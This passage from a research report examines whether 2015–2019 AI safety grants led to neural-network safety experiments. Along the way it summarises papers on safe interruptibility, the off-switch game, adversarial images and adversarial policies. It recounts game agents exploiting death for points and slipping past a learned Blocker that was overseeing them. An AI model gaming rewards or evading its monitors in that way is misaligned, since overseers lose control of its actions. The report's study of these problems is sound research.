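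Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a different set of instructions, such as "stop moving". An agent is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s, and correct an entry after each step. Q-learning moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. Sarsa moves it towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. If the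 operator forces a stop, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the state and action that led to it, while Q-learning ignores the stop. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, unless it updates with the action it would have chosen itself.

An agent that is stopped every time may never explore enough to learn its task, so the button must sometimes fail during learning, and it becomes fully reliable only in the limit. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite set of states and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They don't cover DeepMind's Atari player, which used a form of Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The paper's last result concerns an ideal agent that no computer could run, and the paper contains no experiments.

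Armstrong was FHI's Alexander Tamas Fellow at the time, according to the institute's announcement of the paper. Tamas, an investor, had funded a programme on AI safety there. Armstrong therefore had a salary for AI safety work and a co-author at DeepMind, one of the leading deep learning companies, but continued to do theoretical work. The paper's result was a theorem. The Tamas programme, the Leverhulme Trust and MIRI then supported *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which Armstrong wrote with Sören Mindermann. It proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an irrational agent wants, even if we prefer the simplest explanation.

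### Human intervention in Atari games

A year after the interruption paper, an FHI group did train neural networks to study a safety question. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to get a deep reinforcement learning agent, whose neural network learns by trial and error, to master a game without a single catastrophic mistake. This is hard because such an agent normally learns that an action is disastrous by trying it.

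For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a second neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

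Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each of three games. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

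In a comparison where agents only received a large negative reward for each catastrophe and nobody blocked them, they never stopped causing catastrophes altogether. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it had few reminders of why, and it had to go back in to learn again. Attempts to enter the zone became much rarer when the researchers switched off further learning.

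The most interesting failure was in Road Runner, where deep learning agents discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn. An early Blocker prevented this until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. That position apparently looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

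The scheme would not scale to harder problems. The human time needed is the time per decision, multiplied by the number of frames seen for each catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed for training. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. If an agent already avoided the forbidden zone and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, the same calculation would give 110 days. The paper acknowledges that the result is modest, but it is clearly neural-network safety work.

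### Did the grant produce the experiment?

Evans, the paper's senior author, seems to be the best example so far of a researcher who received funding and then did safety work on neural networks. The acknowledgements list two sources of support, FHI and FLI grant 2015-144846. But Evans's proposal for that grant was unrelated to Atari. Programs that use people's choices to infer what they want usually assume that people choose perfectly, which is false of anyone who procrastinates. Evans proposed to drop that assumption, and the abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* doesn't mention neural networks.

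The same grant number appears on three papers. In December 2015 Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman of Stanford published *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, which used probabilistic models of people with false beliefs and inconsistent desires. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by David Abel, John Salvatier, Stuhlmüller and Evans, presented a scheme for human guidance that does not depend on the learning program's inner workings. *Trial without Error* built on it six months later.

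The grant alone can't explain why the research changed, since the grant stayed the same. Evans's collaborators had changed. Goodman was a cognitive scientist who worked on probabilistic models, and Abel worked on reinforcement learning. Jan Leike, by then a safety researcher at DeepMind, and David Krueger, a deep learning researcher, commented on the Atari paper. The experiments used Gym, OpenAI's free software for running Atari games, and ready-made learning agents that OpenAI had also released. Neither existed when FLI made the award. Two of the authors did the watching themselves, and the Pong Blocker was a tiny network, so the experiment probably cost little beyond salaries.

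The grant still mattered because it supported all four authors, and nobody seems to have held Evans to the original plan. Without it, the group might not have had time to try something new. But Armstrong had comparable support and closer ties to DeepMind, and he kept working on proofs. Evans was already writing programs and testing them against data, which made neural networks a smaller step for him. Most likely, the flexible money let him follow new colleagues and free software into that work.

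In Farquhar's figures for 2016 and 2017, Evans's project accounts for about $150,000, compared with about $3 million for the rest of FHI and the joint centre. Part of the $150,000 went to work that did not use neural networks.

### Unspent money and closure

After 2018, FHI had trouble spending its money. It grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, yet a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which had little administrative capacity for hiring and froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account.

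Open Philanthropy continued to fund FHI and had given it more than $20 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. It sent one grant of $400,000 for administration through a separate charity. The governance team left the university in 2021 to avoid the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

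Sandberg, an insider, admits that the account is not unbiased, and the faculty would presumably tell the story differently. Sandberg also criticises FHI for putting too little effort into its relations with the faculty, misjudging how its messages would sound to other parts of the university, and keeping an informal structure for too long as it grew. The freeze came too late to explain why FHI did so little with neural networks before 2016. The obstacles to hiring from outside philosophy were older, and FHI would have faced them in 2013 even with a larger budget.

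## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round

MIRI and FHI had studied AI safety for years before their budgets grew, and both spent most of the new money on expanding their existing work. FLI's 2015 grant round also offered money to researchers outside those two organizations. Open Philanthropy described it as the first set of grants that explicitly aimed to support mainstream academic work on the subject. If a lack of money had kept machine learning researchers out of AI safety, they should have applied to this round.

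### From Puerto Rico to 37 awards

FLI had existed only since 2014 and ran almost entirely on volunteers. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In January 2015 it brought 79 people to a conference in Puerto Rico. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI and Skype, paid for the event. FLI's 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*, credits the conference with an open letter on beneficial AI that more than 8,600 people signed, a document setting out research priorities, and Musk's $10 million.

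The letter seems to have prompted Musk's gift. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Musk decided to give after seeing that the signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, where Musk was an adviser, said in its notice of the gift that it expected most of the money to go to technical AI research (CSER, 2015).

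On 22 January FLI published a call for proposals worth about $6 million. It offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and larger grants for centres on AI policy and forecasting. The research had to make AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable, and FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far stronger than it was then. The call listed four topics in computer science:

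- verification
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't still do something unwanted
- security against people who try to manipulate the system
- control, or keeping people meaningfully in charge once the system is running

The list did not mention neural networks, though a proposal about them could have fitted under any of the four.

Applicants had until 1 March to send a short summary, a draft budget and a CV. Tegmark (2015) reported that month in *AI grant results* that about 300 had applied, requesting about $100 million in total. FLI later put the sum at $105 million, or about $350,000 per applicant. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts assessed these, a panel ranked them in late June, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline*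 (2015) lists payments starting on 1 September and the multi-year grants ending in August 2018.

Open Philanthropy joined while the selection was under way. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-stage applications with help from Dario Amodei, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals without money. Amodei argued for 11 proposals that probably wouldn't have reached the second stage otherwise. Ten of them reached it, and four of those won grants. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the June meeting its staff settled on $1,186,000, enough to pay for every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

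Open Philanthropy's grant also let FLI work around the requirement to spend Musk's gift evenly over three years. A one-year project would use part of the first year's $2 million and leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two years, so FLI could not have given out the full $6 million if it supported any short projects. Lempel helped redesign about ten budgets to fit the schedule, and Open Philanthropy's money made room for shorter projects.

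About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line before Open Philanthropy made its offer. Its $1,186,000 contribution comes to about $148,000 for each of the eight, almost exactly the average for the round's 32 research projects, so the estimate is plausible. But FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other budgets. After reading their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy thought six were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

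### Where the money went

FLI has published different totals for the round. It announced about $7 million in July 2015, listed $7.1 million in its annual report, and now lists $6.5 million on its page for the round. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6,704,830.

The largest figure is probably the money available, since Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 come to just under $7.2 million. Adding Open Philanthropy's grant to Musk's full $10 million gives $11.2 million, which explains the Future of Life Institute (FLI) headline *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The smallest figure may be what FLI finally paid. The awards were recommendations, a committee could reduce or end a multi-year grant each year, and losing one or two projects would be enough to reduce the total from $6.7 million to $6.5 million. This is a guess, since FLI doesn't explain the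 difference.

FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, of which $2.6 million (about 89%) went to the grantees as first instalments. Farquhar's assumption that the grantees spent nothing that year can still be right, because the money reached their universities only in the autumn.

The table sorts the 37 awards by each project's main question, regardless of its proposed method. FLI's page has abstracts or summaries for 34 of them. The table sorts the other three by title: one on verifying physical systems that AI controls, one on autonomous weapons and one on ethics in group decisions.

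| Subject | Awards | Total ($ thousand) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, law, economics and forecasting | 9 | 2,249 | The Oxford–Cambridge policy centre; legal liability for harm by robots |
| Machine learning on unfamiliar or hostile data | 5 | 810 | Detecting when a model is about to fail |
| Proof, reliable reasoning and explanation | 4 | 751 | Robots that explain their choices |
| Learning what people want | 5 | 740 | Inferring preferences from imperfect choices |
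| Ethical rules for machines | 3 | 675 | Programs that make moral judgements |
| Design of advanced agents | 4 | 582 | Agents that modify themselves safely |
| Many AIs interacting | 3 | 450 | Trading algorithms and financial crises |
| Workshops and training | 4 | 449 | A summit on AI and jobs |
| All awards | 37 | 6,705 | |

A few awards could go elsewhere. The largest is the $200,000 study of trading algorithms, which could count as economics.

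Technical research received about $4 million across 24 projects. This was 60% of the total, more than the roughly half FLI had expected to spend on computer science. Almost none of the technical money went to work on neural networks. Policy, law and economics received about a third of the total, close to what FLI had expected, and two-thirds of that went to the policy centre at FHI and Cambridge. Education received less than half of its expected 15%.

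### Three neural-network projects

Of the 34 published project descriptions, two mention deep learning and one more mentions a neural network. All three projects proposed training or testing networks to study a safety question, so they count as neural-network safety work. Their awards total $240,042, which is 3.6% of the round and 6% of its technical funding. The two deep learning projects received $141,642 of that.

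Fuxin Li, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, received $121,642 to study when a deep network will be wrong. The project dealt with adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures that an optimisation program has altered to make a network misclassify them. The changes are too small for a person to see. Most researchers tried to build networks that would label such images correctly. Li's team thought this was unlikely to be safe enough, because there are far more possible adversarial images than normal ones and no training set could cover them.

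Instead, the team tried to detect the altered images. It passed signals from the early layers of an image-recognition network through a series of simple classifiers, each trained to tell normal pictures from altered ones. An attacker would have to fool several classifiers as well as the network. After the first year, Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* that the method caught 90% of the altered images while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of the normal ones. The team could also recover most of the original images by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it.

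These results covered only the kind of attack the team had tried. An attacker who knew about the detector might find another kind, and Li planned to test new attacks and other networks in the second year. The project is still a clear case of neural-network safety work. It ran for at least two years and cost FLI less than a fifth of what Farquhar assumed one company researcher would cost over that time.

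Kaj Sotala's project received $20,000, the smallest award in the round. Sotala wanted to find out whether AI systems could learn concepts the way people do, since a system meant to respect human values needs roughly the same idea of what they are. He planned to review the literature and try to teach "moral concepts" to existing deep learning systems. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) describes the plan but no results. The paper that followed, Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, is conceptual. It argues that the usual notion of a preference doesn't capture what human values are, and it builds a different definition from reinforcement learning theory, research on emotion and moral psychology. The $20,000 would hardly have paid for much experimental work as well.

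Seth Herd of the University of Colorado received $98,400 to study AI with a motivational system like the brain's. His group already had a neural network model of how people make motivated decisions, and proposed to run it in a very simple simulated environment while it learned. The researchers wanted to know whether the system would keep its original motivations, and whether its internal concepts would shift during training until the same goal meant something different. The project tested a neural network on recognisable safety questions, but the model came from neuroscience and couldn't perform useful tasks, so the work had little connection with the systems that were winning image-recognition contests.

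Four other projects come close. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, Percy Liang of Stanford, Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne and Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago all proposed to study learning programs that fail on unfamiliar data or on data that an attacker has altered. Neural networks have both faults, but the four abstracts describe general statistical methods and don't mention neural networks. Ziebart, for example, wanted programs to assume the worst case consistent with past data, so that they would be less confident in unfamiliar situations. Including these four projects would raise the total to about $928,000, or 14% of the round, which is a generous estimate of what the applicants proposed.

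Some grantees later changed direction. Evans's $227,212 helped to pay for the Atari experiments at FHI, which the proposal had not mentioned. Dietterich's $200,000 award was for detecting "unknown unknowns", meaning features of the world that a system's designers did not anticipate. In 2019 Dietterich and Dan Hendrycks published *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which tests how well image classifiers handle ordinary damage to pictures, such as noise and blur. The paper acknowledges a grant from FLI, almost certainly this one. Neither award had changed in size, but by then there were more collaborators who worked on deep learning and more interest in how it fails.

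### The 43 publications

FLI's page also lists 43 publications from the round. None of their titles is about neural networks or deep learning.

| Subject of publication | Number |
|---|---|
| Ethics, law and strategy | 13 |
| Theory of ideal agents | 7 |
| Probabilistic inference, privacy and proof | 7 |
| Learning preferences, and planning | 5 |
| Reliable machine learning | 5 |
| Self-improving and general AI | 4 |
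| Robots that describe what they did | 2 |

MIRI's researchers wrote most of the papers on ideal agents, including the one on logical induction. The closest to neural-network safety work is probably a paper by Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang on estimating a model's error rate on unlabeled data that differs from its training data. The method could be useful for neural networks, but the paper is about learning systems in general.

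This zero understates even the first year, because the list, which FLI calls a selection, leaves out Li's work on adversarial images. The list also ends around the start of 2017, before most of the multi-year projects had finished. FLI told Open Philanthropy that the round had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, presumably these, but several are working papers or technical reports, and one is a report from 2013, two years before FLI awarded any money. It is fairer to say that by the end of 2016 the round had produced one substantial line of neural-network safety research, Li's, among more than 40 publications on other things.

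### Did small awards keep deep learning out?

Open Philanthropy noticed the gap at the time and offered a partial explanation. On the advice of the first-round reviewers, FLI had told finalists that they were more likely to succeed if they asked for less than $100,000, although the call had advertised $100,000 to $500,000 per project.

Applicants also had to write a long proposal for this smaller sum. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing and mentioned the pressure on budgets. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might have contributed, and that this might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners.

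This is good evidence in that Open Philanthropy's staff had read the proposals and knew which had been withdrawn. But it is a cautious guess, because the staff never discussed the withdrawals with the applicants and didn't say how many of the withdrawn proposals involved deep learning. FLI has kept the rejected and withdrawn proposals confidential, so nobody outside the process can check.

The advice seems to have influenced budgets. Five of the 32 research projects received between $98,400 and $100,813, as one would expect if applicants were aiming at a threshold. But larger requests also succeeded, with 21 of the 32 projects receiving more than $100,000 and seven receiving exactly $200,000. An applicant who withdrew because of the advice may have given up a sum that the panel would have approved.

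FLI's other rules were a poor fit for an expensive laboratory. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), applicants could request modest computers but not computing facilities, and too high a budget could rule out a proposal. Universities could take no more than 15% of a grant for overheads, and some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate this themselves. FLI encouraged people from industry to apply, but a nonprofit had to administer the grant, and none of the 37 winners applied from a technology company, where many of the best deep learning researchers worked by 2015.

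FLI funded 37 projects through multi-year grants that averaged about $60,000 a year. At the average request of $350,000, the same money would have paid for about 20 projects. Some applicants were unhappy that FLI made smaller grants to more people. With hindsight, fewer and larger grants would have been a better way to start laboratories, but in 2015 nobody knew which approaches would matter, and Open Philanthropy was pleased with the variety.

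Award size does not seem to have been the main obstacle to work on neural networks, since none of the five largest research awards went to a project that mentioned them in its title or published summary. Those awards went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley ($342,727), Francesca Rossi at Padua ($275,000), Liang ($255,160), and Stefano Ermon at Stanford and Benya Fallenstein at MIRI ($250,000 each). Russell proposed a mathematical theory of how a machine could learn a person's goals, Ermon wanted guarantees for probabilistic reasoning, and Fallenstein continued MIRI's existing agenda. Li ran experiments on deep networks with an award less than half the size of Liang's.

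The check covers only people who applied and won, so it isn't decisive. Someone who needed $500,000 for a deep learning project might have left the competition before the panel met. But the check makes one version of the small-budget explanation unlikely, because academics could afford useful experiments on neural networks with an FLI grant, at least if they already had a laboratory.

A better version of this argument is that the grants were too small to be worth a busy researcher's time. A 15-page proposal for $100,000, with a new review every year, was not attractive to a deep learning specialist who could earn an industry salary. If so, the shortage was still partly one of money, but fixing it would have taken enough to change what people chose to work on, which is much more than the cost of the experiments.

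### Relabelled work

FLI knew that researchers might describe their usual work as safety research to get a grant. In its rules, FLI called this "fishing for money" and promised to reject such proposals and to stop funding any that got through. Open Philanthropy later had the same concern.

Open Philanthropy's staff sorted many of the projects into groups, but had low confidence in the sorting because they had not studied the projects in depth. They considered four especially likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed unlikely to have happened without the round, and were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have supported them directly. Eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, who would probably have done similar work anyway. At least some of the six policy and strategy projects might also have gone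 ahead without the round.

If the work would have happened anyway, the money did not remove a shortage. The small-budget explanation fully accounts for only the nine, and perhaps some of the other four, out of 37. That is a meaningful result for a field that had two institutes the year before, but it is less than the growth in Farquhar's totals would suggest, because those totals also include relabelled work.

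The publications don't show how common relabelling was. Four of them are about sampling from probability distributions or estimating quantities that take too much computation to calculate exactly, which are ordinary topics in computer science. These four could be relabelled work, but they are also what Ermon's proposal promised, because an autonomous car that estimates probabilities badly could be dangerous. It's hard to tell which description is right without knowing what the group would have done with a different grant.

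Relabelling existing work as AI safety should, if anything, have helped deep learning researchers. Many academics were already studying why neural networks make mistakes, and they had the computers and students to do it. Some of this work would have fitted FLI's call with little change, and even a small grant would have been welcome. Yet only one such project appears among the winners. Either these researchers thought the award wasn't worth the effort, or they did not see AI safety as their subject, or the panel turned them down. The first possibility supports the small-budget explanation. The second supports something closer to the framing explanation, in which mainstream researchers had never thought of their work as AI safety.

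The round probably did more to change that attitude than to fund experiments. Its grantees organised or attended 87 workshops. The most relevant was *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, which Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang and others ran at a leading machine learning conference in June 2016. Participants discussed how to train classifiers that resist attacks and how to make learning agents avoid risks. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field and the round had made AI safety look more legitimate to researchers in neighbouring areas. It also thought its own $1,186,000 had added relatively little to these wider benefits, because the round would have gone ahead without it. Lempel believed taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth the time.

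FLI didn't close this gap with the rest of Musk's gift. In 2018 it awarded another $2 million to ten projects (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*), and none of their titles mentions neural networks. Grantees could now pay for cloud computing, but the call for proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2017, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*) was limited to research relevant to AGI, on the grounds that many newer groups were already working on the problems of existing machine learning.

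## Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant for a research centre at Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy promised $5,555,550 over five years to Stuart Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whereas FLI had made small awards with yearly reviews. Russell, a co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, had won the largest research award in FLI's round. If small, short awards had kept academics from experimenting on neural networks, CHAI was much better placed to run such experiments.

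### The award and the hiring

Open Philanthropy wanted a place where researchers could learn about AI safety and perhaps decide to make a career of it, and where people already in the field could spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would help establish the subject within machine learning. Its study of how philanthropists had built other fields was unfinished, but suggested that they very often funded new academic centres. It knew of no mainstream academic as senior as Stuart Russell, the centre's director, who was more focused on the risks that worried it most. Its grant to MIRI that month was less than half the average yearly amount it gave CHAI.

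Open Philanthropy showed its caution most clearly in a forecast it recorded with the grant. It saw a 50% chance that in two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year, which was more than the grant alone could pay for, and have a reasonably good reputation in the view of at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

| | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Russell's estimate for the first year, if fully funded | 1.5 to 2 |
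| Russell's estimate for later years | about 7 |
| The grant, averaged over five years | 1.11 |
| Farquhar's estimate of spending in 2016 | 0.05 |
| Farquhar's forecast of spending in 2017 | 0.50 |

Russell had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of this was already committed. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, which would have brought the centre's funding to roughly $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy thought the competition for that grant was too strong to justify waiting for the result, and knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial sum soon.

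Most of the money was meant for people. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Conn (2016) quotes Russell as hoping to find excellent PhD students and postdocs and start training them. At the average rate, the grant would have supplied about $1.5 million by the end of 2017, while Farquhar's two figures add up to $550,000. Farquhar's figures are rough, but a lag of this size is to be expected, because American universities admit PhD students once a year and the 2016 intake had already arrived when Berkeley announced the centre on 29 August. Students admitted with the new money could start in autumn 2017 at the earliest.

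Rohin Shah, who had been studying programming languages at Berkeley, switched to AI safety and joined that autumn. CHAI also recruited Andrew Critch, one of the three researchers who had started MIRI's machine learning agenda. By September 2020, CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 25 PhD students, a few postdocs and a staff of five (Russell 2020, *Progress Report*). A record six PhD students joined that autumn. The centre's yearly workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 90 in 2019, and to 150 when it moved online in 2020.

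It is unclear whether the forecast came true. Open Philanthropy expected a graduate student to cost at least $60,000 a year, so 25 students would need at least $1.5 million a year, and the staff and postdocs would bring the total above $2 million. But these headcounts are from 2020, two years after the forecast's deadline, and some students had their own fellowships.

### A machine that is unsure of its goal

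Russell started by criticising what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume they have stated it completely and correctly. CHAI proposed replacing this model with three principles: a machine should aim to help people realise the future they prefer, be explicitly uncertain about what they prefer, and treat their behaviour as evidence of those preferences.

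*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised these ideas mathematically. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was Russell's PhD student, and his co-authors Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel became co-investigators at CHAI. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour, assuming that they act optimally. It has two faults as a way of giving a machine the right goals. A robot that copied the reward of a person making their morning coffee would want coffee for itself. And a person who simply makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never learns where the spare beans are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

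The paper's answer is a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, S
- a set of actions for each player
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible preferences, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on which θ in Θ is the true one
- a starting distribution over states and preferences, and a discount γ on later rewards

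The game starts with a randomly chosen state and θ, and only the human sees θ. Both players observe each other's actions and receive the same reward at every step. The robot can get more reward by learning θ, and the human can get more by teaching it, so both behaviours follow from the game and don't have to be programmed in.

In one example in the paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is best for the first turn and is worth 1.02, and the robot then infers that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that the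 human values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice loses 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.1 on the second. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. A human who considered only the first turn would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Solving such games in general takes an extremely large amount of computation, because when two players each have private information, the best plan may depend on everything that either has seen. Here the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game therefore reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that some best plan depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. Their proof assumes that the two players can agree on a joint plan beforehand, which the researchers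 concede is infeasible with real people.

The experiment was a simulation on a grid, with no neural network and no real people. A simulated human steered a robot during the first half of each run, and the robot then acted alone on what it had inferred about the human's preferences. The reward for each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot made better estimates and got better results when the human chose an instructive route than when the human took the most rewarding one.

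The robot is still modelled as an agent that maximises a utility function. Its fixed objective is to maximise the human's reward, and the human has a single, unchanging reward function for it to discover. The new element is that the robot doesn't know this function, which matters for safety. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same four researchers showed that such a robot will let a person turn it off, because it takes the person's decision as evidence that carrying on would be bad. As CHAI points out, the argument fails if the robot becomes wrongly certain that it knows what people want. Russell's group and MIRI were thus working with the same kind of ideal agent, but Russell's group aimed its papers at leading machine learning conferences and used the field's ordinary vocabulary.

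The game also predates the grant. The paper first appeared in June 2016, and Russell and Dragan had taught a course called *Human-Compatible AI* that spring. The acknowledgements list DARPA, FLI, a Berkeley centre for research on self-driving cars, and CHAI. CHAI did not yet officially exist, so it was probably added later. Small grants had been enough to produce the centre's founding idea.

### From linear rewards to neural networks

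*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) lists Open Philanthropy in its acknowledgements, alongside CHAI, FLI, the US Air Force's research office and the National Science Foundation. The paper came out in November 2017, fifteen months after the award. It deals with a designer who leaves something out of a reward function. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that follows her instructions literally will drive straight through any lava it later meets.

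The remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted. It assumes that the probability of her writing a given reward is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is how well the resulting behaviour would serve her true wishes on the *training* map, and β is how good she is at designing rewards. It then infers which rewards she may have meant. Since the training map had no lava, a reward that punishes lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot remains unsure about lava and plans a route that does well even under the worst of the plausible rewards.

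In the tests, 5% of the squares on the new map were lava. The robot that reasoned about Alice's intentions entered the lava less often than the literal robot, even when it had no label for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into the familiar types. The classifier could mistake lava for the literal robot's target, while the other robot had the harder task of inferring Alice's wishes from behaviour planned on squares that the classifier had already labelled. The caution also has a drawback, since such a robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too.

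This is experimental work on a safety question, but the maps are small grids and the rewards are linear, which the paper calls a key limitation. Under this report's definition, neither it nor two follow-ups from 2018 count as neural-network safety work. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Sören Mindermann, Shah, Adam Gleave and Hadfield-Menell, kept the linear rewards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, used planning algorithms to solve the two-player game with exponentially less computation.

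The change came at the end of 2018, when Gleave and Russell took part in a study of inverse reinforcement learning for video games, and Hadfield-Menell and Marc Khoury posted an analysis of the altered images that fool classifiers. The clearest case was *Adversarial Policies* (May 2019), in which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked neural networks that controlled simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

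The new blocker won 86% of games, against 47% for a normal one. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers blindfolded the runner by replacing its information about the opponent's position with a fixed value. The blindfolded runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but it beat the new one 99% of the time, so the attack depended on the runner seeing its opponent. Training the runner further against the new blocker cut the blocker's success rate to about 10%, but when the researchers repeated their method, they found another blocker that won at least as often, this time by tripping the runner up.

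The paper is clearly neural-network safety work, and it was cheap to produce. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores, and the runner was a trained network that OpenAI had made publicly available. The acknowledgements name no funder, but the 2016 grant probably paid for part of the work, since all six researchers were at Berkeley, Russell was one of them, and CHAI lists the paper among its results. Another co-author, Sergey Levine, shared a separate Open Philanthropy grant with Dragan.

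### Why it took almost three years

*Adversarial Policies* appeared 33 months after the award. Recruitment explains some of this delay. If the first new students arrived in autumn 2017 and needed a year to learn the field, papers on new subjects would start to appear in late 2018, as they did. Gleave's first papers in CHAI's publication list date from 2018.

But the centre did not have to wait for students to acquire the skills, because one of its own investigators was doing neural-network safety work within six months of the award. In February 2017 Abbeel co-wrote *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* with Sandy Huang and researchers elsewhere. They altered the images that game-playing networks received in four Atari games, and found that networks trained by each of three standard methods were vulnerable. CHAI's list of publications omits this paper, although it includes one that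 Huang, Abbeel and Dragan posted the same month about robots communicating their goals. The omission may be an oversight, since the list of roughly 180 items includes work on auctions and the psychology of choice. The centre's main line of research remained assistance games.

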